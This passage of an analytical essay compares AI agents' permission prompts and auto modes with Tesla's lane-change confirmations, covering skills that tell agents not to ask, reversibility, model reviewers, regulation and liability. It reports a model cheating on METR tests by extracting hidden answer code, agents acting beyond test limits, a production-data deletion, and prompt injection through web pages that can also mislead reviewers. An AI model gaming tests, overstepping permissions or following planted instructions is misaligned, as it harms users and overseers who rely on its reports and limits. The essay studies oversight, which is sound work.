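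The survey can't show how large each cause is, because the respondents were volunteers, many of them recruited online, who described their own behavior. Nearly half said they read requests carefully. That is hard to reconcile with how rarely Anthropic's testers noticed a dangerous command, although the two groups and their tasks were different.

### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

Some pressure comes from people who neither make the agent nor use it. Developers share "skills", packages of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A skill for publishing software, for instance, might tell the agent to run the tests, update the version number and upload the result without asking for confirmation. Anyone who installs the skill also gets the instruction not to ask, perhaps without having read it.

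Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, searched 1.53 million English-language skills on GitHub for instructions that reduce human oversight. They used a list of phrases to find possible examples, labeled 2,097 passages by hand or by having a person check a model's labels, and trained software to classify the rest. About one skill in 17 contained such an instruction. Of these instructions, 70.1% applied unconditionally, rather than only in tests or after the user had given permission.

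Instructions to tighten oversight were 2.7 times as common as instructions to loosen it, but the riskier skills generally didn't have stricter instructions. After allowing for how much oversight guidance each skill contained, those that installed software packages had 1.8 times the odds of containing an instruction to loosen oversight, and lower odds of containing one to tighten it. Skills that changed a project's shared history were the main exception, with twice the odds of containing an instruction to tighten oversight.

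The figures overstate the danger in one respect. About a third of the loosening instructions concerned options such as "--yes", which answers another program's questions in advance. Programmers have long used these options to keep automatic scripts from getting stuck, and many are harmless. The study also counted the instructions in skills but didn't measure how often agents follow them. An instruction not to ask can't by itself switch off a permission check in the surrounding program, but it can remove a pause that depended only on the agent choosing to ask.

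Convenience probably explains these instructions better than capability does. Someone who writes "don't stop between tasks" doesn't know which model will use the instruction, so it can't reflect how reliable that model is. The instruction may then spread widely. Half of all copies of the skills containing such instructions came from 2.4% of the groups of similar skills, and people who edited a copied skill rarely changed what it said about oversight. Sanko and Tian's findings don't suggest that people who copy skills are becoming more willing to take risks, since copying didn't make instructions that loosen oversight more common overall.

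### Pressure to keep the checks

Companies that buy agents have reasons to restrict them. Approving commands interrupts the engineer, but the employer owns the database that a bad command might delete. Anthropic therefore lets administrators choose a default permission mode for the whole organization or turn auto mode off. Most car owners have no such administrator, since the person who finds the reminders irritating also controls the settings.

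Administrators can also loosen restrictions. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, partly so it could stop maintaining lists of permitted commands. Central control allows a careful decision, but it also lets one person loosen the settings for hundreds of others.

Many users are wary too. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to decide each time, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never let it act with full administrative rights over the computer. A company that ignored these limits might lose customers. But stated limits are a weak safeguard when people are busy, as in Yan's experiment, where participants approved actions they had earlier said an assistant should never take.

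Fear of damage also affected the companies that develop the models. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after agents acted outside the limits of their tests. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported that it paused training again in September. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted some security evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the release of a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

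These decisions delayed products the companies wanted to sell, so commercial pressure doesn't always determine what companies do. They are also evidence against the idea that better models need less supervision, because the companies were worried about their most capable systems. But the pauses concerned training, testing and an unreleased model. Anthropic kept reducing approvals in products already on the market, including through changes to the default in August and October.

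## Where the parallel fails: time, reversibility and scale

Carmakers and AI companies may feel similar pressure to interrupt people less, but doing so is more dangerous for some actions than for others. A lane change and an agent's command differ in how long a person has to object, whether anyone can undo the result and how much a single permission covers. These differences make the agent safer than the car in some ways and more dangerous in others.

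### Time to answer

An agent that asks before deleting a folder can wait an hour for an answer, and the folder will usually be unchanged. A car on a highway can't wait that long, because a gap that was safe when the car proposed a lane change may have closed by the time the driver looks up. With the stalk confirmation off, the driver has only a few seconds to stop the maneuver. Companies that make agents can therefore offer a complete stop until somebody has read the request properly, which carmakers can't.

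The best reply is that letting the agent wait is rarely practical. In an example from Wang and colleagues, asking Claude Code to reorganize the part of a program that handles logins can trigger dozens of permission prompts. If the user takes ten minutes to notice each of 40 prompts, the agent spends nearly seven hours waiting. The user can avoid this by sitting at the screen or by letting the agent go ahead without asking.

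An agent that acts without asking permission can give its supervisor even less time to react than a car does, since many commands finish almost at once. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent worked four times as fast, its supervisor would have half an hour to follow work that takes a professional two hours.

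### What people can undo

Programmers had good ways to reverse mistakes long before they had agents. Version control systems such as Git record a project's history, so a developer can put an agent on a branch, a separate line of work, and discard the branch if the result is bad. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach while it works. To secure agents, *Parallax* (2026) proposes that software save enough information before any destructive action to reverse it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* accepts that full autonomy may be justified in a closed environment where an agent can't affect the outside world. A driver-assistance system has no disposable copy of the highway on which to try a lane change, and a fatal crash can't be undone.

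However, many people want agents because they affect the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own context, which software can always roll back by deleting recent text, from changes to the world, which it can only partly reverse. The recipient of a misdirected email may already have read it. A payment may come back only if the other party cooperates, and lost production data, as in the Replit incident, may be gone unless someone kept a backup. *Parallax* recommends human approval for such irreversible actions.

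In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes by how fully their effects could be undone. They judged that 333 only read information. Of the remaining 203, they put 115, or 57%, in the least recoverable class. These counts don't show how often agents use each tool.

The ratings are also drafts from a small company. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched. Of the other 73, 67 moved to a less recoverable class. Undoing an action is evidently harder to define than it sounds. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

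- Someone has a full record of the earlier state.
- The person or agent doing the restoring can write it back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

Restoring the earlier state can also cause new damage. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed another paragraph, and restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work. Merging the versions preserved both edits when they were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits needed a further decision. Git's documented way to undo a commit, a saved set of changes, also didn't fully restore the project if the commit had completed a merge.

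When exact restoration is impossible, software can sometimes compensate, for instance by refunding a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes systems that prepare a compensating step for each action and run these steps in reverse order if the task fails. Such systems seem uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability it found and says reversing payments and deletions is rarer still.

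### A branch, a database and two highways

Suppose a developer lets an agent run a project's database update script without asking, and the agent occasionally writes an update that empties a table. On a throwaway branch with its own copy of the data, the developer makes a new copy and loses ten minutes, worth $10 at the $60 hourly wage used earlier. Suppose the same mistake on the production database costs $100,000 in lost orders and repairs.

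With the figures used earlier (one harmful command in 10,000, a person who catches 80% of them and 17 cents per answer), each prompt prevents this much damage on average:

- On the branch: 1/10,000 × 0.8 × $10 = $0.0008
- On the production database: 1/10,000 × 0.8 × $100,000 = $8

Loosening the permission is sensible on the branch, where the prompt costs about 200 times what it saves, but reckless on the production database, where it saves nearly 50 times its cost. Even someone as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6%, would save $1.36 per prompt on the database.

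Suppose a Tesla changes lanes without confirmation and fails to detect a vehicle beside it. If another vehicle is in the way once in 10,000 lane changes on a nearly empty highway and once in 20 on a crowded one, a collision is 500 times as likely on the crowded highway. Light traffic makes a collision rarer, but one could still kill someone, whereas giving an AI agent a disposable copy of the data makes its mistakes less harmful.

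The developer can also set the limits before the agent starts, by giving it a password that opens only the copy. This works even if the agent confuses the two databases. But a highway can fill up within minutes, and the car has to detect the change with its own sensors. If Tesla required confirmation only in traffic, a car that failed to detect a motorcycle might also fail to request confirmation.

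How well the branch limits damage depends on its setup, though. Git protects the files on the branch but not a database those files connect to. If the project's settings contain the production password, a script on the throwaway branch can empty the real table. A backup helps, but restoring one from an hour ago also removes every order placed since. Waghmare and Sufi produced a small version of this problem when they removed a table that an agent had created. The database looked as it had before, but they had also erased a row that someone else had added to the table.

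### How much one permission covers

The driving comparison understates how much a person can permit with one "always allow". A driver who turns off lane-change confirmation gives up approval only of lane changes, though the car may make one at a terrible moment. Permission for an agent to run scripts can cover almost anything the user's account can do, and a command's name is a poor guide to its effects. For example, database commands that begin with SELECT normally read data, but Waghmare and Sufi warn that such a command isn't necessarily read-only, because it may call a function that does something else.

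A developer can define some of an agent's permissions far more exactly than Tesla can define a safe lane change. Wang and colleagues mention a rule that lets an agent read files only inside one project folder. Software can check each request against that rule without guessing what the agent or the user meant. Enforcing a rule against unsafe lane changes would require judging what the surrounding drivers are about to do.

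Exact rules still have to cover the right things. Wang and colleagues cite one system in which a language model wrote only 71% of the rules needed. Tesla has also moved toward broader permissions, since a driver who turns on Full Self-Driving accepts its handling of both traffic signals and lane changes.

### A second opinion before the action

An agent's command can wait while a second model examines it. In a car, automatic emergency braking steps in when a collision looks imminent, after the car or driver has made the mistake. A cabin camera checks whether the driver is watching, not whether the next lane change is safe. A carmaker could build a separate system to judge each lane change, but it would have to do so almost instantly.

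The agent's reviewer has more time but often has a harder question to answer. Emergency braking can work without knowing where the driver wants to go, because nobody wants to hit a truck. But deleting a folder might be what one user asked for and a disaster for another. Wang and colleagues argue that better models can't fully solve this, because the user may never have stated the information the reviewer needs. They add that an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the reviewer in the same way.

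They conclude that people must remain the final authority, partly because none of the 21 products they surveyed relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. That count dates from April 2026 and no longer supports the conclusion well, since Anthropic has made auto mode the default for many of its users. The objection about missing information is stronger. Missing information limits how good a model reviewer can become, but that doesn't show that people do better in practice. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

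Cars are also vulnerable to errors that affect both the system and its checker. If the steering and the emergency braking use the same camera, glare can make both fail at once.

### People who want the agent to fail

Glare, snow and faded lane markings can confuse a car, but they don't change tactics when the manufacturer fixes a weakness. Someone planting hidden instructions in a web page or email can. This makes a low failure rate less reassuring. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

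1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63

A vandal could paint false lane markings on a road, but would have to go there and would affect only the cars that passed, while a malicious web page can affect any agent that reads it. Millions of ordinary miles are reasonable evidence of how a driver-assistance system will handle ordinary roads, but an agent's record on even millions of ordinary tasks is little evidence of how it will handle an attack that nobody has tried yet.

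This is probably the largest gap in the comparison, but the reports Zhong and colleagues collected show that agents do plenty of damage without an attacker. Limits on what an agent can do help whether or not there is an attacker.

Waghmare and Sufi tested one such limit on recorded runs from two sets of agent tests. Once an agent had read any data, their rule required approval before it could send information anywhere not on an approved list. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks, and the rule would have paused all 29 to ask the user. A simpler rule, based on whether an action read or wrote data, would have paused 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the simpler rule would have produced 1,895 prompts, and the stricter one would have added only nine.

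All 11 additional cases depended on treating a request for a web page as a possible way to leak data, so the result may not hold for other kinds of attack. The rule also only triggers a request for the user's approval, so approval fatigue could still lead the user to allow an attack.

### One person, many agents

A driver supervises one car, but by mid-October 2026 more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's figures. Agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5. A researcher who did nothing but check that work would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it (60 ÷ 5.7). These researchers aren't typical users, since they work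 at an AI company and the median researcher's agents use about $2,400 of computing a day at list prices.

Copies of a model also share its flaws. If 1,000 agents each have an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day, about ten will fail that day. If they share a flaw that a rare kind of file triggers, none may fail for months, and then all those that receive such a file may fail on the same day. The months without failures would make the agents look safer than they are.

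Like AI agents, cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake, which is partly why NHTSA's inquiry into degraded camera views covers more than three million Teslas. Shared software also lets the manufacturer fix a flaw in every car remotely. The larger difference is that a driver supervises one car, while one person may supervise many agents. This is less alarming if the agents work on separate branches, because the person can then judge the finished work without watching each agent.

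### How fast each technology improves

If agents improve much faster than cars did, their makers might reasonably remove confirmation steps much sooner. The usual measure of agents' progress is METR's 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes a person two hours, and doesn't mean the agent can safely run unattended for that long.

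*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, which used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to The Information's account of the results, cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

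Tesla's driver assistance was Level 2 in 2015 and is still Level 2, while AI agents have moved on to longer tasks. This contrast exaggerates the difference because the two kinds of progress are measured differently. METR measures the length of tasks that agents can complete with a 50% success rate, whereas Karpathy's "march of nines" is a measure of how often a system fails at the same task.

A simple assumption makes a rough conversion possible. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, making it fail a tenth as often on a short task requires a horizon ten times as long, which takes log₂10, or about 3.3, doublings. Each additional nine would then take:

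- about 23 months if the horizon doubles every seven months,
- about 12 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, and
- 20 to 30 months at the pace Karpathy described for Tesla, two or three nines in five years.

On this estimate, agents used to gain reliability about as fast as Tesla's software did and now gain it about twice as fast. Even so, an agent that succeeded on half of 40-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes. Marcus objects more generally, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a 50% success rate does not measure reliable performance at all.

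The assumption is crude, because a GPT-5 agent's failures weren't spread evenly across tasks. On tasks close to its horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR expects similar trends at higher success rates but says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks.

The estimates are also imprecise for recent models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. In METR (2026), only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest were estimated. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

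METR (2026) found that the model cheated on one task by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. It was capable enough to get around the rules and did so, which is a poor reason to give it wider permissions. Mistakes also rarely carry a penalty in METR's tasks, a limitation that METR lists itself and Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. An agent can therefore achieve a longer time horizon without becoming less likely to cause damage.

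Progress on real work looks slower. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours, less than a tenth of the work week in METR's tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between such data and the forecasts is growing. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have assigned different tasks as the models improved, and harder tasks would hide some of the progress. But other tests on real work also found serious limits. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

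There is better evidence that progress has accelerated. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

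The fast improvement of AI agents weakens comparisons with a decade of driving, because an approval prompt that prevented many mistakes in January may prevent few by December. But the person answering the prompt doesn't improve as fast, and may pay less attention as mistakes become rarer.

### What still carries over from driving

The evidence about drivers who have only a few seconds to step in applies to agents that act without asking. Agents that wait for approval give people unlimited time to answer, but that doesn't help someone who has stopped reading the requests, so the more relevant evidence for these agents is how quickly the Tesla volunteers learned to dismiss reminders.

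Reversibility changes the advice more than any other difference. Tesla couldn't make a bad lane change harmless, so it depended on the driver's attention. A developer who can discard a branch has little reason to approve every command an agent runs on it, and doing so uses up attention that is more useful when the work reaches a live database or a customer. But drivers could use Autosteer beyond the highways Tesla designed it for, and an agent can similarly use a permission meant for a branch in production unless it has no access to production.

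This warning matters more for agents than for cars, because agents have broader permissions and strangers may try to exploit them. A second checker is useful for both, especially if it doesn't rely on the camera or text that misled the system it checks.

People have difficulty watching one car, which is good reason to doubt that they can watch 16 agents. Reviewing finished work is more realistic, provided the agents couldn't do anything irreversible before the review. Models change quickly, so a company that removes a prompt based on a safety test needs to repeat the test when it replaces the model.

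## Rules, incident reports and liability

When a company that makes agents replaces its model, it decides for itself whether to repeat the safety test that justified removing a prompt. In Europe, by contrast, an authority tests every update to Tesla's driver-assistance software before release and can refuse it, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*. No US authority approves such software in advance.

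### Approval before release or investigation afterwards

According to the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks them once they are on the road. No federal safety standard required drivers to confirm lane changes, so Tesla did not need permission to make the confirmation optional in 2019. NHTSA can demand information, investigate a suspected safety defect and order a recall. But makers usually file recalls themselves, as Tesla did with recall 23V838, 28 months after the investigation of Autopilot began.

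In Europe, a carmaker needs approval before it sells a vehicle, and the technical rules come largely from UNECE, a United Nations commission. Its Regulation 79 covers steering. Under an amendment reproduced by MarkLines, an assisted lane change starts when the driver deliberately switches on the indicator.

This rule probably explains why Tesla drivers in Ireland must still confirm each lane change, since the company had the same commercial reasons to remove that step there as in the United States.

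### How the UN rules loosened

The UN rules have since moved in the same direction as Tesla's American software, though more slowly.

| Rule | Date | How a lane change may start |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 79 | Before Regulation 171 | The driver switches on the indicator |
| Regulation 171, original version | In force September 2024 | The driver starts it or confirms the system's proposal |
| First amendments (01 series) | Proposed December 2024, since adopted | The system may start it, under new requirements |
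| Second amendments (02 series) | Adopted June 2026 | The system may start it, hands-off on motorways or hands-on on any road |

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) distinguishes maneuvers that the driver commands, those that the driver confirms and those that the system initiates. The driver must approve the second kind beforehand and can veto the third. The original version has detailed requirements for confirmation. The system may propose a maneuver only for a justifiable reason, must give the driver enough time to answer, and may not proceed unless the driver confirms. It must then check again that the lane is clear and the reason still exists, in case the gap has closed while the driver was deciding. In that version, the main requirements section for system-initiated maneuvers contains only the word "Reserved".

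The first amendments filled that gap and also allowed the car to skip some requests to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). When delegates discussed the second set, which went further, in January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked something similar. The chair of the drafting group answered that each phase added uses and that none was meant to correct safety deficiencies in the one before, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026).

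The regulation itself went through feature creep. The delegates debated each step in public, a chance Tesla's customers never had, but the question about evidence applied to them as much as to the company. The session's chair reminded them that this regulation, like any other, should improve safety, and said the group would welcome safety data from all delegations. Norway's representative supported the stricter driver monitoring in the new version but worried that the changes brought driver assistance too close to automated driving. UN members adopted the amendments in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

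The European Transport Safety Council, a campaigning body, objected in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) that a camera can detect whether a driver is facing the road but not whether the driver is thinking about it. The original regulation acknowledges this and also warns that drivers are likely to supervise a system less closely as it improves.

Its attention rules are still more specific than any that apply to agents. The car must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds, and looking at the instrument panel counts as looking away. The Model 3 volunteers described earlier, who turned to the display whenever an alert appeared there, would have failed that test. The car must also disable the system for the rest of the trip if the driver repeatedly fails to respond.

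### Tesla waits for a vote

The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised for Dutch roads in April 2026. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes 18 months of work that included more than 1,000 test runs, over 3,000 hours of testing and data from 1.8 million kilometers of European driving. The authority also required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

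By late November nearly a dozen countries had followed. Approval for the whole EU needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. A committee was due to consider the request on December 15 and might vote on it then. If the committee refused, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, along with the national approvals based on it, according to the Danish road authority.

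Other governments have already obtained changes. Tesla originally let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, but it agreed with Germany to cap that at 10%. An American regulator would have had to open an investigation to get a similar concession. France has said it won't authorize the system as it stands.

The safety evidence is more contested. The RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometers (15 million miles) with the software "without any relevant incidents". Tesla has cited an American average of one accident per 500,000 miles, at which ordinary drivers would have had about 30 accidents over that distance. Dutch roads are different, but zero is so far below 30 that "relevant" probably excludes many ordinary collisions. The RDW also became more modest in its assessment, calling the system safer than other driver-assistance systems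 when it issued the approval but "at least as safe" in June.

The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* summarizes a Reuters investigation in which seven traffic-safety researchers said Tesla's European sample was too small to compare crash rates. Tesla had instead measured events such as hard braking and honking, and had compared cars driven by its own engineers with cars driven by ordinary owners. Engineers paid to supervise the software are not representative of commuters in their second year of ownership.

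Another weakness of approval in advance is that the maker pays for the review. According to the same summary, Tesla disputed a bill for €365,000, and the RDW proposed a less thorough examination. The RDW says it assesses all makers objectively and independently. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it does, because Tesla asked for its European safety file to stay sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026).

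### Insurers side with the tap

IIHS still wants the driver to start or confirm every automated lane change, and its *Partial automation safeguards* lists this as one of the requirements for a good rating. A car that changes lanes by itself therefore loses credit regardless of its crash record.

IIHS can't force a carmaker to do anything, but a poor rating is bad publicity. In IIHS's survey *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation*, drivers overwhelmingly preferred to start lane changes themselves. This weakens the claim that customers demanded automatic lane changes, although respondents might find it tedious to start every lane change on a long drive. The preference may also fade with use, as it did for some of the programmers who stopped reading prompts.

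### Who hears about a crash

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 and more automated systems. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA learned of 510 of the 956 crashes in the Autopilot investigation through these reports. For some of them, investigators had neither video nor logs and relied on Tesla's written account.

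NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on June 16, 2025. Companies previously had to file some reports within one day of learning of a crash. They now have five calendar days, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. They also no longer have to report a crash that another company has already reported, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

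Neither change seems very damaging. Five days is soon enough to spot a pattern, and duplicate reports can make a count less accurate. The incoming administration's advisers had reportedly wanted to abolish the order. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) welcomed its survival but complained that the new version did little about companies that fail to report. NHTSA also warns that companies sometimes misclassified their systems, filing Level 2 systems as fully automated ones or the reverse.

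Regulation 171 has a narrower window, covering crashes in which the system was on or had been on within the last five seconds. If a driver switched it off ten seconds before impact, the crash would appear in the American data but not necessarily in the European data. Unlike the American order, the regulation also requires the maker to report, at least once a year, how far its cars have driven with the system active. A European authority can therefore calculate crashes per kilometer.

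The public mostly can't work out how often cars using driver assistance crash. The US regulator, NHTSA, publishes crash reports without the number of miles driven, and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) complains that the EU has no central agency to record and investigate these crashes.

### What agent makers have to report

The AI incident laws in place by late 2026 are aimed at catastrophes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious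 injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has a similar purpose and a 72-hour deadline. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include serious harm to property as well as to people. A separate duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest because the EU delayed it in July 2026.

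Suppose an ordinary coding agent deletes the customer records of an online shop. The table shows who would have to tell a public authority.

| Law | Who must report | Would it cover the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| California's act | The model's developer | No, unless it was part of something far worse |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The model's developer | Probably not, for the same reason |
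| EU AI Act | The model's developer | Perhaps, if the loss counts as serious harm to property |
| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | The shop | Yes, within 72 hours, unless the people in the records are unlikely to be at risk |

Only the last row is a clear yes, because the GDPR, which predates coding agents, treats the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. But the shop reports to a privacy regulator, which has no particular reason to ask about permission modes. If 200 shops lost data to the same flaw in the same agent, dozens of authorities might hold a few reports each, and none would necessarily notice the pattern. NHTSA found the pattern in Autopilot crashes because the reports reached one office under one manufacturer's name. American breach laws help even less because they mostly cover data that an outsider has obtained.

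### Could anyone order a prompt restored?

No authority approves permission defaults before release, so any objection would have to come afterwards. In the United States, it would most likely come from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026, that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can use an inquiry to obtain internal documents, including any that explain why a company changed a default, but an inquiry doesn't by itself require the company to reverse the change.

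In an FTC settlement announced in December 2022, Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to turn off voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers. To use the same power against an agent's permission mode, the FTC would have to show that the mode substantially harmed consumers, that they couldn't reasonably avoid the harm, and that the benefits didn't outweigh it.

A company could answer that the harm is avoidable because anyone can bring the prompts back with one setting. The FTC might reply that few people change a default whose risks they don't understand. Anthropic could cite its tester study as evidence of the benefits. The agency would have an easier case against a company that removed the prompts without replacing them.

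The European Commission can require the developer of a very powerful model to reduce a serious risk and, as a last resort, can restrict or withdraw the model. That power concerns risks on a European scale. An agent's default permissions are also part of the program around the model, so a law about models is hard to apply to them. NIST, the American standards agency, started an initiative on AI agent standards in early 2026, but its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

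Employers can act faster than any regulator described here, because an administrator can turn off auto mode for a whole company in an afternoon. Individual subscribers can change only their own settings.

### A jury divides the blame

Tesla has always said that the driver is responsible, and governments largely agree. stol.it's *Tesla verabschiedet sich in Europa vom Namen „Full Self-Driving“* quotes Germany's transport ministry as saying that drivers remain "100 percent responsible" for safe driving. A federal jury in Miami divided responsibility differently in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

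In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame, partly because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had oversold it.

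On August 1, 2025, the jury set compensation at $129 million and assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. It added $200 million in punitive damages against the company:

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal.

The verdict undermines the idea that a warning in the manual transfers all responsibility to the supervisor. It is less relevant to removing a confirmation step, because the crash didn't involve a lane change. It is also one jury's view of one crash, and over 80% of the award was punitive damages, which courts award only for especially bad conduct. Still, $243 million is large enough for a company to take seriously, equal to about a quarter of the deferred revenue Tesla recognized in 2025.

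### Names that promise too much

California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading customers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. An administrative judge agreed and proposed a 30-day suspension of the company's licenses to make and sell cars in the state. In December 2025 the department adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to comply. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension. Tesla sued to have the finding reversed.

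NHTSA had made a related criticism when it closed its Autopilot investigation, saying the name suggested that drivers weren't in control, while rivals used words such as "assist" or "team". In October 2026 Tesla renamed its system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after pressure from Germany, but kept the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States.

No comparable rule governs what companies call an agent's settings. A month after Tesla gave up "Autopilot" in California, GitHub introduced it as the name of Copilot's most permissive level. Anthropic's "--dangerously-skip-permissions" errs toward alarm, but a quarter of interactive sessions still started in bypass mode, so an alarming name evidently has limited effect.

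### When an agent does the damage

Agent makers also put responsibility on the user, much as Amazon did when it blamed user error for the Kiro outage. The person whose files an agent deletes is usually a customer who has agreed to the maker's terms. This gives agent makers a protection that Tesla lacked in the Miami case, because Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to its terms.

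OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 cap its liability at $100 or whatever the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Suppose an agent destroys $100,000 worth of work belonging to someone who pays $200 a month, and a court divides the blame as the Miami jury did:

- Without the cap, the maker would owe $33,000.
- With the cap, it would owe $2,400.

American courts are also generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses when a faulty product hurt nobody and physically damaged nothing else, so a customer might recover little even if the cap were invalid. If the shop's customers are harmed, they will probably sue the shop, which would then have to seek the money from the agent's maker under the same terms.

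A new EU product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness, and they can't exclude that liability by contract. It covers the destruction of data only if the data isn't used professionally, so a family could claim for photographs lost to a defective agent, but a company couldn't claim for a lost production database.

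No court appears to have decided who pays when an agent oversteps its user's instructions and destroys something. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) comes near the question, but it involved a chatbot that only produced text. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages to a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

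The other concerned a real agent. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose browser agent shopped in users' Amazon accounts. An appeals court then put the order on hold. The judge thought Amazon would probably succeed in arguing that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. If that view prevails, a user's consent may only partly determine what an agent is allowed to do.

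### No count of harm per action

Courts and regulators will find it hard to judge whether an agent is reasonably safe, because agent makers do not publish a rate of harmful actions per action taken, the equivalent of crashes per mile. Anthropic's comparison of harm in real sessions covers only flagged sessions. OpenAI's 10,000 sample actions show what its reviewer blocked, but not what went wrong among the actions it allowed.

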